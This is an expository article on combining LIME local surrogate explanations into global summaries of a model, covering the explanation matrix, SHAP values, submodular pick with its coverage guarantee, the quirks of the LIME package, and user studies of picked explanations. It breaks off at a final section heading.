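# Combining Local Surrogate Explanations into a Global Summary of a Model

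## What is a local surrogate explanation, and why combine many of them?

A machine-learning model takes a description of a case, such as the words of a review or the columns of a loan application, and returns a number or a label. Many accurate models, such as deep neural networks and random forests, use so many steps that nobody can follow the computation by reading the parameters. Researchers then treat the model as a black box, which means they send it inputs, record the outputs, and reason from the pairs. Here, f denotes the black-box model and f(x) its output on an input x. For a classifier, f(x) is usually the probability of one class.

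A local surrogate explanation is a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, that approximates f near a single input. Its weights explain the prediction for that input. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *ExplainReduce* that an accurate description of a complicated function everywhere may have to be as complicated as the function, which defeats the purpose. A reasonably smooth function is often nearly linear close to one input, so a simple model can approximate it there. But a person who has to approve or repair a model wants to know how it behaves in general, and a separate explanation for each input doesn't show this well. Several methods therefore combine local explanations into a summary of the whole model.

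### How LIME explains one prediction

The standard way of fitting a local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

Suppose a classifier f gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. LIME makes several thousand copies of the review, each with a random set of words deleted, and runs f on every copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy missing two words counts more than one missing twenty. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the output of f on each copy from ones and zeros recording which words the copy still contains.

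In symbols, let z be an altered copy, z′ its list of ones and zeros, and g the linear model. LIME looks for the g that makes this weighted squared loss small:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the copies. D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width or bandwidth, sets how fast a copy's influence fades with its distance from x. With a large σ, distant copies count almost as much as near ones.

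A linear model with hundreds of non-zero weights would explain little, so Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K of them. Because finding the best K features exactly is intractable, they approximate them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives many weights to exactly zero, and then fit the selected features' weights by least squares. The procedure uses only f's outputs. For a random forest of 1,000 trees and 5,000 altered copies, the procedure took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016.

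A surrogate's trustworthiness is usually judged by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of f. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures fidelity as root-mean-square error and finds that LIME's error is larger and more variable than that of a newer variant. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first theoretical analysis of LIME, found that a LIME surrogate's local error generally stays above zero even when f is linear. A second requirement is stability, which *ABLE* (2025) defines as robustness to small changes in the input or in the random seed. LIME is also known to have problems with stability, and any noise in the individual explanations carries over into a summary built from them.

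### What a weight means

For text, a word's weight estimates how much its presence raises or lowers f among the altered copies. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) derived the limits of these weights as the number of copies grows. If f is 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. If f is linear in the words' TF-IDF scores (a word's frequency in the document, scaled up when the word is rare elsewhere), each weight is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient in f times its score in that document. The same word can therefore have different weights in two documents even though its coefficient in f is the same. The weights also depend on the bandwidth, which they know of no principled way to choose. In one of their examples, "came" has a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive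 one above 0.2.

Tables of numbers need more care, because nobody can delete an income from a loan application the way one deletes a word. The default version of LIME cuts the range of each feature into four bins holding equal shares of the data. Each altered copy gets a random bin for every feature and a random value within it, and the linear model receives a 1 if the copy landed in the same bin as the original input and a 0 otherwise. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, showed that for a large bandwidth and p bins the weight of feature j comes to

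βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · (average of f when feature j is in the input's bin − average of f overall)

LIME's weight for a binned feature compares the input's bin with the rest of the range, so it differs from a slope. Suppose f rises by 2 for every unit of some feature, and the sampled values in the four bins average 1, 3, 5 and 7. Inputs in the lowest bin then get a weight of −8 for this feature, those in the next about −2.7, then +2.7, then +8. The feature has the same effect everywhere, but the sign of its weight also depends on whether the input's value is low or high. A change of sign among LIME weights therefore does not prove that the effect changes direction. With binning switched off, LIME's weights come close to gradients, and this feature would have nearly the same weight for every input.

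The neighbourhood is also wider than the word "local" suggests. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the default settings, a copy that falls in a different bin from the original on every feature still gets about half the weight (e^(−2/3), or 0.51) of a copy that matches the original's bin on every feature. Two inputs that fall in the same bin on every feature receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

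### Why one explanation does not describe the model

The 2016 paper is explicit about the limit: "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". A feature that matters across the data may be irrelevant around one input, and the reverse. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use a function that makes the point cleanly:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ ≤ 0, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ > 0

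A perfect local explanation at an input with x₆ well below zero would list only x₁ and x₂, but a reader who took it for a description of all of f would be wrong about every input with x₆ above zero.

A single explanation can expose a fault in a model, but finding out how far the fault extends requires looking at the whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are left over from message headers. They had to count to learn that "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts and that 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

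Explaining every input answers that question only in principle, since nobody will read thousands of explanations. But many of them are redundant, which makes a short summary possible. Seppäläinen and colleagues observed that similar inputs tend to have similar local models where f is smooth, and that a neighbour's local model often predicts f for an input almost as well as the input's own.

### The explanation matrix

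Most methods of combination start from the same object, the explanation matrix W. It has one row per explained input and one column per feature, and each cell holds the local weight of that feature for that input. Here is an invented example, for a model that predicts the probability that a borrower defaults, with K = 2:

| | Income | Debt | Age | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | −0.30 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
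| Applicant 2 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Applicant 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.40 |

Each row of the matrix is one explanation. For Applicant 1, income lowers the predicted risk and debt raises it. Each column shows what one feature does across the data, and summarizing it requires choosing how to combine the weights. The weights for age add up to zero. Adding their absolute values instead gives age a score of 0.30, the same as income, whose score comes entirely from one applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues store absolute values in W, which removes the difference in sign between Applicants 2 and 3 before any weights are combined. The matrix here keeps the signs because many of the problems a summary can have depend on them.

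With K = 2, a zero in W means only that two other features were chosen ahead of this one, and f may well still use it. W also omits the constant term of each local model, which is needed to reproduce a prediction from a row. It omits the fidelity of each row too, so a surrogate that fits badly looks the same as one that fits well.

### SHAP values

Much of the evidence on combining explanations uses a different local score, the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from the average output of f and reveals the features of x one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's SHAP value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. The values add up exactly to the difference between f(x) and the average output, which LIME weights need not do, and there is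 no cap of K. For a linear f with independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is its coefficient times (xⱼ − the average of xⱼ). In the earlier example with slope 2, a feature with a value of 7 and an average of 4 gets a SHAP value of 6, where LIME gave 8. Kernel SHAP, one way of estimating these values, runs LIME's regression with a different weighting of the samples and no penalty on complexity. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that LIME's own weighting does not satisfy the axioms that define Shapley values. SHAP values are less local than they look, however. Amoukou and Brunel show that in the two-part function above, x₃ and x₄ generally get non-zero values even at inputs where they do not affect f's output, because the calculation averages over cases in which x₆ is still unknown.

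### Four kinds of summary, and one alternative

The simplest summary of many local explanations is a small selection of them. The user sees a few whole rows of W, each with its input, chosen so that together they show the important features without repetition. Submodular pick, from the original LIME paper, does this. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, class it as a global explanation by "ensemble", meaning a set of examples that represents the model.

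Another approach reduces each column of W to one number, a global importance score, and ranks the features by it. *NormLime* (2019) uses a weighted average of the absolute weights in the column. These scores are compact and easy to compare, but they don't produce predictions, so we can't directly check their fidelity to f.

A small set of local models can be checked this way. Seppäläinen and colleagues keep a handful of the surrogates as complete functions, including their constant terms, and assign each input to the one that best predicts f at that input. They report that as few as five surrogates can approximate f well on many problems.

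The last kind, a summary per region, divides the inputs into groups within which f behaves in roughly one way and describes each group separately. K-LIME, as *MeLIME* (2020) describes it, clusters the data and fits one simple model to each cluster. Amoukou and Brunel group inputs by which features matter for each input, so two inputs far apart in the data can share a group.

All four compete with a more direct approach, the global surrogate, which is a single simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to the outputs of f over the whole data distribution. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both local and global explanations as simple models with low error on some region. The region is a ball around one input for a local explanation, and the whole range of inputs on which people mean to use f for a global one. A global surrogate has its own ambiguity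 because, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) notes, trees with quite different structures can imitate the same black box. But it needs far fewer queries to f. Explaining 1,000 inputs with LIME at 5,000 samples each takes five million queries, while a global surrogate can be fitted with one query per input.

The drawback is that one simple model has to fit everywhere. In the earlier two-part function, if the features are independent and x₆ is positive as often as negative, the best single linear model gives each of x₁ to x₄ half its true coefficient, which is wrong for every input.

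## How does submodular pick choose which explanations to show?

Submodular pick chooses a few rows of the explanation matrix W for a person to read. Ribeiro and colleagues represent the reader's limited time by a budget B, the number of explanations the reader is willing to look at. Submodular pick uses the explanations to choose which inputs to show, whereas earlier tools for choosing individual predictions to inspect, such as ModelTracker, relied on the raw inputs and the model's outputs.

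### The algorithm

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run LIME on each of n inputs and store the absolute weights in W, so that Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i.
2. Give each feature j a global importance score, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), the square root of the sum of its column.
3. Start with an empty set V. Add the explanation that raises the feature coverage of V the most, and repeat until V holds B explanations.

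Feature coverage is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one chosen explanation:

c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V] · Iⱼ

The bracketed term equals 1 if any explanation in V gives feature j a non-zero weight, and 0 otherwise. A feature therefore counts only once, however many of the chosen explanations include it. The pick problem is to find the set V of at most B explanations with the highest coverage. Step 3 solves this approximately with a greedy algorithm, which at each turn adds the explanation that raises coverage the most and never revises earlier choices.

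Ribeiro and colleagues justify the importance score only by the intuition that a feature that explains many inputs should score higher than one that explains few. The square root in the score doesn't change the ranking of the features, but it can change which explanations the algorithm picks. Suppose one explanation contains a single feature with a column sum of 9, and another contains two features with column sums of 4 each. With the root, their coverage is 3 and 2 + 2 = 4, so the algorithm picks the explanation with two features. Without the root, their coverage is 9 and 8, so it picks the one with a single feature. Madsen and colleagues omit the root in their survey's description of the method, so code written from the survey can pick different explanations from code written from the original paper.

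### A worked example

The original paper illustrates the procedure with five documents, five features, and weights that are all 0 or 1. In the version below, feature 2 appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. Feature 3 appears in two, so its importance is √2, about 1.41. The other features appear once each.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Gain as first pick | Gain after document 2 |
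|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 | already chosen |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | | |

Documents 2 and 3 tie for the first pick with a gain of 3.41. If the algorithm picks document 2, document 3 adds nothing, because the reader has already seen both of its features. Document 1 would add only 1 point, for feature 1, while document 5 would still add its full 2 points, so the algorithm picks document 5 next. With B = 2 it then stops, having covered 5.41 of a possible 6.41. Only feature 1 is missing, and no other pair of documents covers more.

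The example also shows that a picked explanation need not be typical. Four of the five documents depend on feature 2, and document 5 resembles none of them. Submodular pick chooses it second because its features are new to the reader.

### Why the greedy choice comes close to the best one

Comparing every possible set soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 explanations contain about eight trillion sets of five. A fast method that always finds the best set is also unlikely to exist, because the pick problem is NP-hard. Such a method would lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

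Vertex cover, one of those problems, can be rewritten as a pick problem. The task is to decide whether guards in B towns can watch every road on a map, if each guard watches all the roads that leave their town. In the pick problem, each town becomes a document, and each road becomes a feature that appears only in the explanations of the two towns it joins. If every weight is 1, every feature has an importance of √2, and B explanations can cover all the features exactly when guards in B towns can watch all the roads. A method that always solved the pick problem quickly would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

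Greedy selection still does well because feature coverage is submodular, which means that gains diminish. If a set S is part of a larger set T, then adding an explanation i to S gains at least as much as adding it to T:

c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ≥ c(T ∪ {i}) − c(T)

In the worked example, the explanation for document 1 adds 3 points if the reader sees it first, but 1 point if the reader sees it after the one for document 2. An explanation adds points only for features the reader has not yet seen, and the number of unseen features never increases as more explanations are chosen.

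Because gains diminish, the greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, or about 63%, where e is about 2.718. To see why, let C* be the highest coverage that any B explanations can reach, and let C be the coverage of the greedy set so far. Adding all B explanations from the best set to the greedy set would raise its coverage by at least C* − C. Because gains diminish, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would gain (C* − C)/B or more by itself. The greedy step picks an explanation that gains at least that much, so each pick closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap. After B picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B · C*, which is always less than C*/e. The guarantee is slightly higher for small budgets, at 75% for two explanations and 67% for five. For coverage problems in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee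 a better fraction than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

Even in a small example, the greedy algorithm can choose a set with much less coverage than the best one. In the loan matrix of the previous section, the importance scores are 0.55 for income, 0.67 for debt, 0.55 for age and 0.63 for late payments. Applicants 1 and 2 tie for the first pick at 1.22, just ahead of Applicant 3 at 1.18. If the algorithm picks Applicant 1, then Applicant 3 adds both missing features, and two explanations cover all four. If it picks Applicant 2, its best next pick is Applicant 3, which adds only late payments. Those two explanations cover 1.85 out of 2.40, or 77%, and don't show the reader that the model uses income.

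Greedy selection also puts the explanations in order. Someone who stops after the first three of ten has seen the same three that the algorithm would have selected with a budget of three, and the guarantee holds for those three as well.

### What coverage counts and what it ignores

The guarantee applies to feature coverage, so the method works only as well as coverage measures how useful a set of explanations is.

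Coverage depends on whether a feature appears in an explanation, not on the size of its weight. Suppose the loan data had a fourth applicant, for whom late payments had a weight of 0.01 instead of Applicant 3's 0.40. Showing the fourth applicant would add the full importance score for late payments, and showing Applicant 3 as well would add nothing more for that feature. A reader could then conclude that late payments hardly matter, even though their importance score came almost entirely from Applicant 3's explanation. Coverage also ignores the sign of a weight. The best pair, Applicants 1 and 3, shows age only where it lowers the predicted risk, and adding Applicant 2, for whom age raises the risk, would not increase the objective.

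Another reason small weights matter more than they should is that LIME usually fills all K places in an explanation, even where f depends on fewer than K features. The leftover places go to features whose small weights may be sampling noise, and each of these features counts as covered. The square root then raises their scores relative to those of features with larger weights. A word with a single weight of 0.0001 scores 0.01, and a word with a single weight of 0.25 scores 0.5, so a weight 2,500 times smaller produces a score only 50 times smaller.

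The square root favours rare features. If all weights are equal, a word that appears in 100 explanations scores only ten times as much as a word that appears in one. Once the chosen explanations cover the common words, an unusual document whose explanation contains ten words found in no other adds as much to the total score as a document that introduces a word found in 100 explanations. This is useful for finding odd behaviour, since a fault in a model may affect few inputs, but less helpful for learning what the model usually does.

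The method also depends on K being small compared with the number of features. If K is large enough to admit every feature, each explanation has a non-zero weight in every column and therefore covers every feature. All the candidates then tie, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Text rarely causes this problem, because the vocabulary is large and each document uses a small part of it. A table with eight columns and K = 10 does cause it, unless the software builds W differently.

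Some of these weaknesses would be easy to repair, because the guarantee holds for any submodular function that never decreases when the set grows. For example, Σⱼ max Wᵢⱼ, where the maximum runs over the chosen explanations, counts each feature at its largest weight among them. Showing late payments at 0.01 would then add only 0.01, and Applicant 3 would still be worth adding. This function can also distinguish between explanations when K is large enough to include every feature. But both it and the original measure only which features the reader sees. They don't measure data coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one of the chosen local models predicts f well, so a set with full feature coverage may still consist of local models that fail on most of the data.

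### The cost of the candidates

The selection takes almost no time. Choosing five explanations from 1,000 requires 4,990 evaluations of the coverage function, none of which involves running f. Step 1 takes nearly all the time, because the algorithm needs an explanation for every candidate before it can discard any. At the speed that Ribeiro and colleagues reported for their random forest, explaining 1,000 candidates takes up to 50 minutes. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took them about ten minutes, so explaining 1,000 would take about a week.

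More careful explanations take longer to compute. VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness*, explained a neural network that uses shelter records from London, Ontario, to predict whether a person will be chronically homeless six months later. To make the weights more stable, they used 40,000 altered copies per explanation, eight times LIME's usual number, and each explanation took about 8.4 seconds. They gave submodular pick 20% of their training and validation records. The full dataset has 109,575 records, so explaining every record in that share would take around two days.

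Explaining fewer inputs is the obvious remedy. In their 2021 survey, Madsen and colleagues mention a proposal by Sangroya and colleagues to choose the candidates with Formal Concept Analysis, which groups objects by the attributes they share. At the time, nobody had tried this on text. A simpler option is to explain a random sample, but a sample can miss rare behaviour. If one input in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a random sample of 1,000 from a large dataset has about a 37% chance of containing none of that group, and then no selection rule can pick an explanation from it.

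### Columns have to mean the same thing in every row

The importance score adds up a column of W, which makes sense only if the column refers to the same feature in every row. This is true for words but not for images, because LIME divides each image into its own superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The seventh superpixel may be a dog's ear in one photograph and a piece of sky in another, so the sum of their weights would be meaningless. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest describing superpixels by something comparable across images, such as colour histograms, but they leave this to future work and list the pick step for images as an open problem. More generally, Madsen and colleagues say that outside tables it is hard to compare explanations well enough to know that they show different sides of a model, and that the method works for text only by treating a document as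 a table of words.

Predictions about networks can satisfy the condition. *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) explains graph neural networks, which make a prediction about one node of a network by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In the paper's experiments, the nodes are scientific publications, the links are citations, and the features record which words a publication contains. To explain a prediction, GraphLIME uses the real publications within two links of the node instead of altered copies. It then fits HSIC Lasso, a form of regression that can detect non-linear relationships and gives each feature a coefficient of zero or more, according to how strongly f's output depends on it. The K largest coefficients form a row of W, and the rest become zeros. Because a word is the same feature at every node, Huang and colleagues could apply submodular pick unchanged,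 and they used it to choose 5 to 30 nodes to show to simulated users. Since the coefficients are never negative, they don't show whether a word raises or lowers the prediction, so W lacks the direction of the effects even before absolute values are taken.

### What the released software does

Many people encounter submodular pick through LIME, the open-source package that accompanies the original paper. Its code follows the three steps but specifies several details that the paper leaves open, and some of them change the result.

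By default, the package draws 1,000 inputs at random, explains each with up to ten features, and returns five explanations. It can also explain the whole dataset. It creates a column of W for each distinct feature name in the explanations. For text, the names are words. For tables, the name of a binned feature is a condition such as "petal length (cm) <= 1.60", so each bin gets its own column.

For example, the iris dataset is a standard table of flowers with four measurements each, so dividing each measurement into four bins gives W up to 16 columns. An explanation can include all four measurements, but only the bin that the flower falls in for each, so it covers four columns. Covering all 16 takes at least four explanations. Binning thus prevents the collapse that occurs when K is large enough to include every feature, and it favours flowers with different values of the same measurement.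 If the user turns binning off, W has only four columns and every flower covers all of them.

The result then depends on how the package breaks ties. When two candidates have equal coverage, it keeps the one that comes later in its list. In the five-document example, it would start with document 3 instead of document 2, which does no harm. In the loan example, it would start with Applicant 2 if that applicant came after Applicant 1, and would leave out income. The list is in random order by default, so the choice between tied candidates is random. When every explanation covers every column, all candidates tie at every step and the package returns the last five in the list. The user then gets a random selection without any warning. Similarly, if the first few picks already cover every column, the remaining picks are random.

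For a classifier, the package by default explains only the class to which f gives the highest probability for each input, so one row of W may hold weights for "atheism" and the next row weights for "Christianity". If users ask for several classes per input, the package adds a feature's signed weights across those classes and then takes the absolute value of the sum. When a model has only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and each feature's two weights are exact opposites. Adding them gives zero apart from rounding error, so the selection has no useful information about which features matter. Keeping the default of one class per input avoids this problem.

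The package also records an R² value for each explanation, which measures how well the local model fits f on the altered copies. The selection code doesn't use this value, so a badly fitting explanation is as likely to be shown as a good one. Users can filter the candidates by R² or at least display it beside each explanation. The selection code doesn't support images because it needs a list of named features from each explanation, and the package's image explanations don't provide one.

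### Two meanings of "SP-LIME"

Ribeiro and colleagues call the combination of submodular pick and LIME "SP-LIME", which produces a set of whole explanations. Later work also uses the name for the importance score Iⱼ without the selection step.

Zanwar, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hybrid and Ensemble Models for Multiclass Prediction of Mental Health Status*, use the name in this second way. They trained models to recognise six conditions, such as depression and stress, from Reddit posts, and wanted to know which kinds of linguistic feature mattered most. They sorted their features into eight groups, such as readability and lexical richness, and ran LIME with each group either present or set to zero. They describe SP-LIME as a method of "aggregating the weights of linear models", compute Iⱼ for each group, and report the results as percentages. Readability has the highest percentage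 for five of the six conditions, including 37% for depression. For stress, lexical richness is highest at 26%, followed by readability at 25%. They don't set a budget, use a coverage function or choose posts. Choosing posts would have served no purpose, because their local models give a weight to all eight groups, so any one post would have covered them all. The percentages are shares of square roots, so a group with half the percentage of another has a quarter of its total absolute weight.

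VanBerlo and colleagues ran submodular pick on their homelessness model and present the result as a single bar chart, with one signed weight for each feature or range of values. The largest bar is for the number of shelter stays in the last 30 days. Being over 52 counts towards a prediction of chronic homelessness, and being 26 or younger counts against it. Submodular pick returns several explanations, and the same range can have a different weight in each, so making a single chart requires merging them. They describe the greedy pick and the resulting list of ranges and weights, but give no rule for merging. They also write that the chosen explanations cover "the model's input space". Because their features are binned, full coverage would mean only that every range with a non-zero weight appeared in at least one chosen explanation. The explanations could still miss combinations of ranges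 that occur in real people's records. For example, an older client with few shelter stays might resemble none of the clients chosen.

The two uses of the name SP-LIME need different checks. If a study reports whole explanations, the reader can look at the inputs and ask how the candidates were sampled and whether K was small enough for the selection to be meaningful. If it reports one number per feature, the greedy algorithm and its 63% guarantee don't affect the result, so the only question is whether the square root of summed absolute weights is a good way to rank features.

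## Do the picked explanations help people judge a model?

A set of explanations with high feature coverage may still not help people judge the model, so experiments with readers are needed to test whether it does. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2016 and found that people judged models better from explanations chosen by submodular pick than from explanations chosen at random. A 2020 comparison found no difference between the two selection methods, although it tested a different skill.

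### The 2016 experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated user had to choose between two models that looked equally good. Ribeiro and colleagues took product reviews labelled positive or negative and added ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could gain accuracy by relying on it. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. They then trained pairs of random forests until the two had validation accuracy within 0.1% of each other but test accuracy at least 5% apart, so the user could not tell from validation accuracy which forest was better.

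The simulated user looked at B explanations and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then used the local models to count how many of each forest's validation predictions would change if the marked features were removed, and chose the forest with fewer changes. Across 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any other combination. Its lead over random pick was largest when the user saw only a few explanations, probably because a large random sample shows most of the artificial features.

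This test suits submodular pick well because the simulated user recognises every planted feature it is shown and gains from each new one, and the algorithm is designed to show as many important features as possible. Real readers, however, may miss a bad feature or distrust a good one.

In the second experiment, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made a similar choice between two classifiers. One was the newsgroup model described earlier, which relied on "Posting" and other leftovers from message headers. The other was the same kind of model, trained after the researchers had removed many such words from the posts. The researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to learn which classifier worked better outside the newsgroups.

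| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test set | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Each worker inspected six documents, with six-word explanations from two classifiers side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The worse classifier scored higher on the original test set, so anyone relying on that score would have chosen wrongly. Madsen and colleagues report that, with LIME explanations, 89% of workers chose the better classifier when submodular pick selected the documents and 75% when the documents were picked at random, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With 100 workers per condition, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. Submodular pick also helped when a cruder method produced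 the explanations. But every worker judged the same pair of classifiers, and the difference might change with another pair.

In the third experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five new workers then edited each of those, which made 50, and a third round made 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved more with submodular pick than with random pick, and the three rounds took under 11 minutes of work per final classifier.

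Workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds with submodular pick and 157 with random pick. Part of that gap arises because submodular pick avoids repeating words, which gives workers more different words to delete. Three rounds could show at most 300 different words, so workers with submodular pick removed, on average, at least two-thirds of the words they saw.

### What the comparison with random pick leaves open

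The best-known experiment in the 2016 paper is evidence that the explanations help, but it did not test the pick method. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed 27 graduate students and professors ten of the model's predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. Everyone saw the same ten photographs, which the researchers had arranged to include a husky in snow and a wolf without it, so the experiment did not compare ways of choosing explanations.

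Where the researchers tested picking, they compared it only with random choice. No group saw a ranked list of features or a global surrogate. Six explanations of six words each contain at most 36 different words. A list of the 36 words with the highest global importance scores would take less time to read and might have exposed the header words just as well.

Lay readers could also recognise the fault easily, because "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Most workers said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words. A loan model would be harder to judge this way, because if its explanations gave a large weight to the number of recent credit checks, most readers could not tell whether that reflected a sound pattern or an accident of the training data.

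People who already know which fault they suspect can measure it directly. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether explanations could identify the fairest of several hate-speech classifiers without a human reader. The researchers ranked the classifiers by the average absolute weight of sensitive words over the validation examples, then compared this ranking with measured unfairness on test data. They advise against choosing a model this way because the explanations were an unreliable guide and often took more computation than measuring the fairness of the validation predictions. Explanations did help to detect biased predictions within a single model. Because the test used averages, it does not show whether a person reading a few whole explanations would choose better. But it suggests that explanations are more useful for discovering an unsuspected fault than for ranking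 models on a known one.

### Learning a model's patterns from picked examples

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, repeated the comparison with random pick on a task where the useful patterns are not obvious to people. They used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by people paid to imagine a stay. A linear classifier told them apart with 86% accuracy. One of its cues was the word "Chicago", which is more common in the fake reviews because people who have never been to a hotel tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

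The study had 480 crowd workers in six groups of 80. Five groups first went through a tutorial and one did not. Three of the tutorials showed ten reviews, each with the classifier's ten most important words highlighted. The researchers chose the reviews at random for one tutorial, by submodular pick for another, and for the third by a variant that counts a feature only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart, so that workers see it again after a gap. The fourth tutorial was a list of written guidelines, and the fifth combined the guidelines with the repeated-feature examples. Every worker then judged 20 new reviews without help. Lai and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, including that selected examples would work better than random ones.

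The data did not support it. Accuracy was around 60% after every tutorial, and no two tutorials differed significantly. Only the group given random examples and the group given guidelines alone did significantly better than the group with no training. With 80 workers per group, the study could have missed a difference of a few points between submodular and random pick, but probably not one as large as the 14-point difference found in 2016. The workers' opinions were a poor guide to how well a tutorial worked. Of those who received both guidelines and examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, though that group was no more accurate than the other trained groups.

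This null result is compatible with the 2016 findings, because the two studies measured different things. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers which of two models was better, and the workers could see the explanations while answering. Lai and colleagues asked people to do the model's task themselves, using what they remembered of the explanations. In interviews before the main study, seven of the 12 participants who saw selected examples resorted to memorising words or matching patterns, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. Submodular pick may make memorising harder, since a set that covers more words gives people more to remember. The explanations came from the linear classifier's own coefficients, so a word had the same weight wherever it appeared. The experiment therefore could not test whether picked examples help people understand a model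 whose behaviour varies from one input to another.

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) used the same reviews and also chose ten tutorial examples by submodular pick, but had no random-pick group. It divided its 100 participants equally among four explanation methods. Those who saw explanations of a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, averaged 5.68 correct answers out of 10 before the tutorial and 5.12 after it. With 25 people, a drop of that size could easily be chance, but there is no sign of learning. They averaged 6.56 when explanations accompanied the questions, while the classifier averaged 9.40. Lai and colleagues likewise found that highlighting words in the reviews being judged, with a colour for each class, raised accuracy to about 70%. In both studies, explanations of the case being judged helped people more than remembered explanations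 of other cases.

### Predicting what the model will do

Asking people what f will output for a new input tests their understanding more directly. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues did this in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) with 46 technically trained participants, 24 of whom saw LIME explanations and 22 SHAP values. The model sorted homes into three price classes using five features. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about housing. Participants first saw one explained home from each class, then predicted f's output for two new homes, both of which f misclassified. They then predicted the output for the same two homes again, with added explanations of inputs near the boundary between classes, including some that f got wrong.

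The number of participants who worked out both the true class and f's mistaken answer rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because everyone answered the same questions twice and no comparison group did so without the extra explanations. Even so, the result suggests a weakness of feature coverage. It ignores whether an input lies near a boundary and whether f is right about it, so submodular pick would include boundary cases and mistakes only by chance.

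Many LIME users were also confused when two homes in the same class had different ranges for the same feature, such as "F1 < 0.26" for one and "0.26 < F1 < 0.36" for the other. Submodular pick favours new ranges when LIME bins the features, so it would show readers more of these apparent inconsistencies. About three-quarters of all participants said the first set of three explanations was not enough to apply to a new home.

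*Best of both worlds* (2021) tests a global summary against no explanation, a comparison the 2016 experiments lacked. It uses image models and explains them with human-understandable concepts instead of local surrogates. Machine-learning researchers and practitioners predicted a model's output with 69% accuracy when they had no explanation, 65% with a global explanation, and 82% with the global explanation plus a local one for each image. So a ranked summary might not have beaten submodular pick in 2016. But the most accurate group had an explanation of each image it was judging, while a reader of five picked explanations has none for the next input.

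### What readers infer from a few cases

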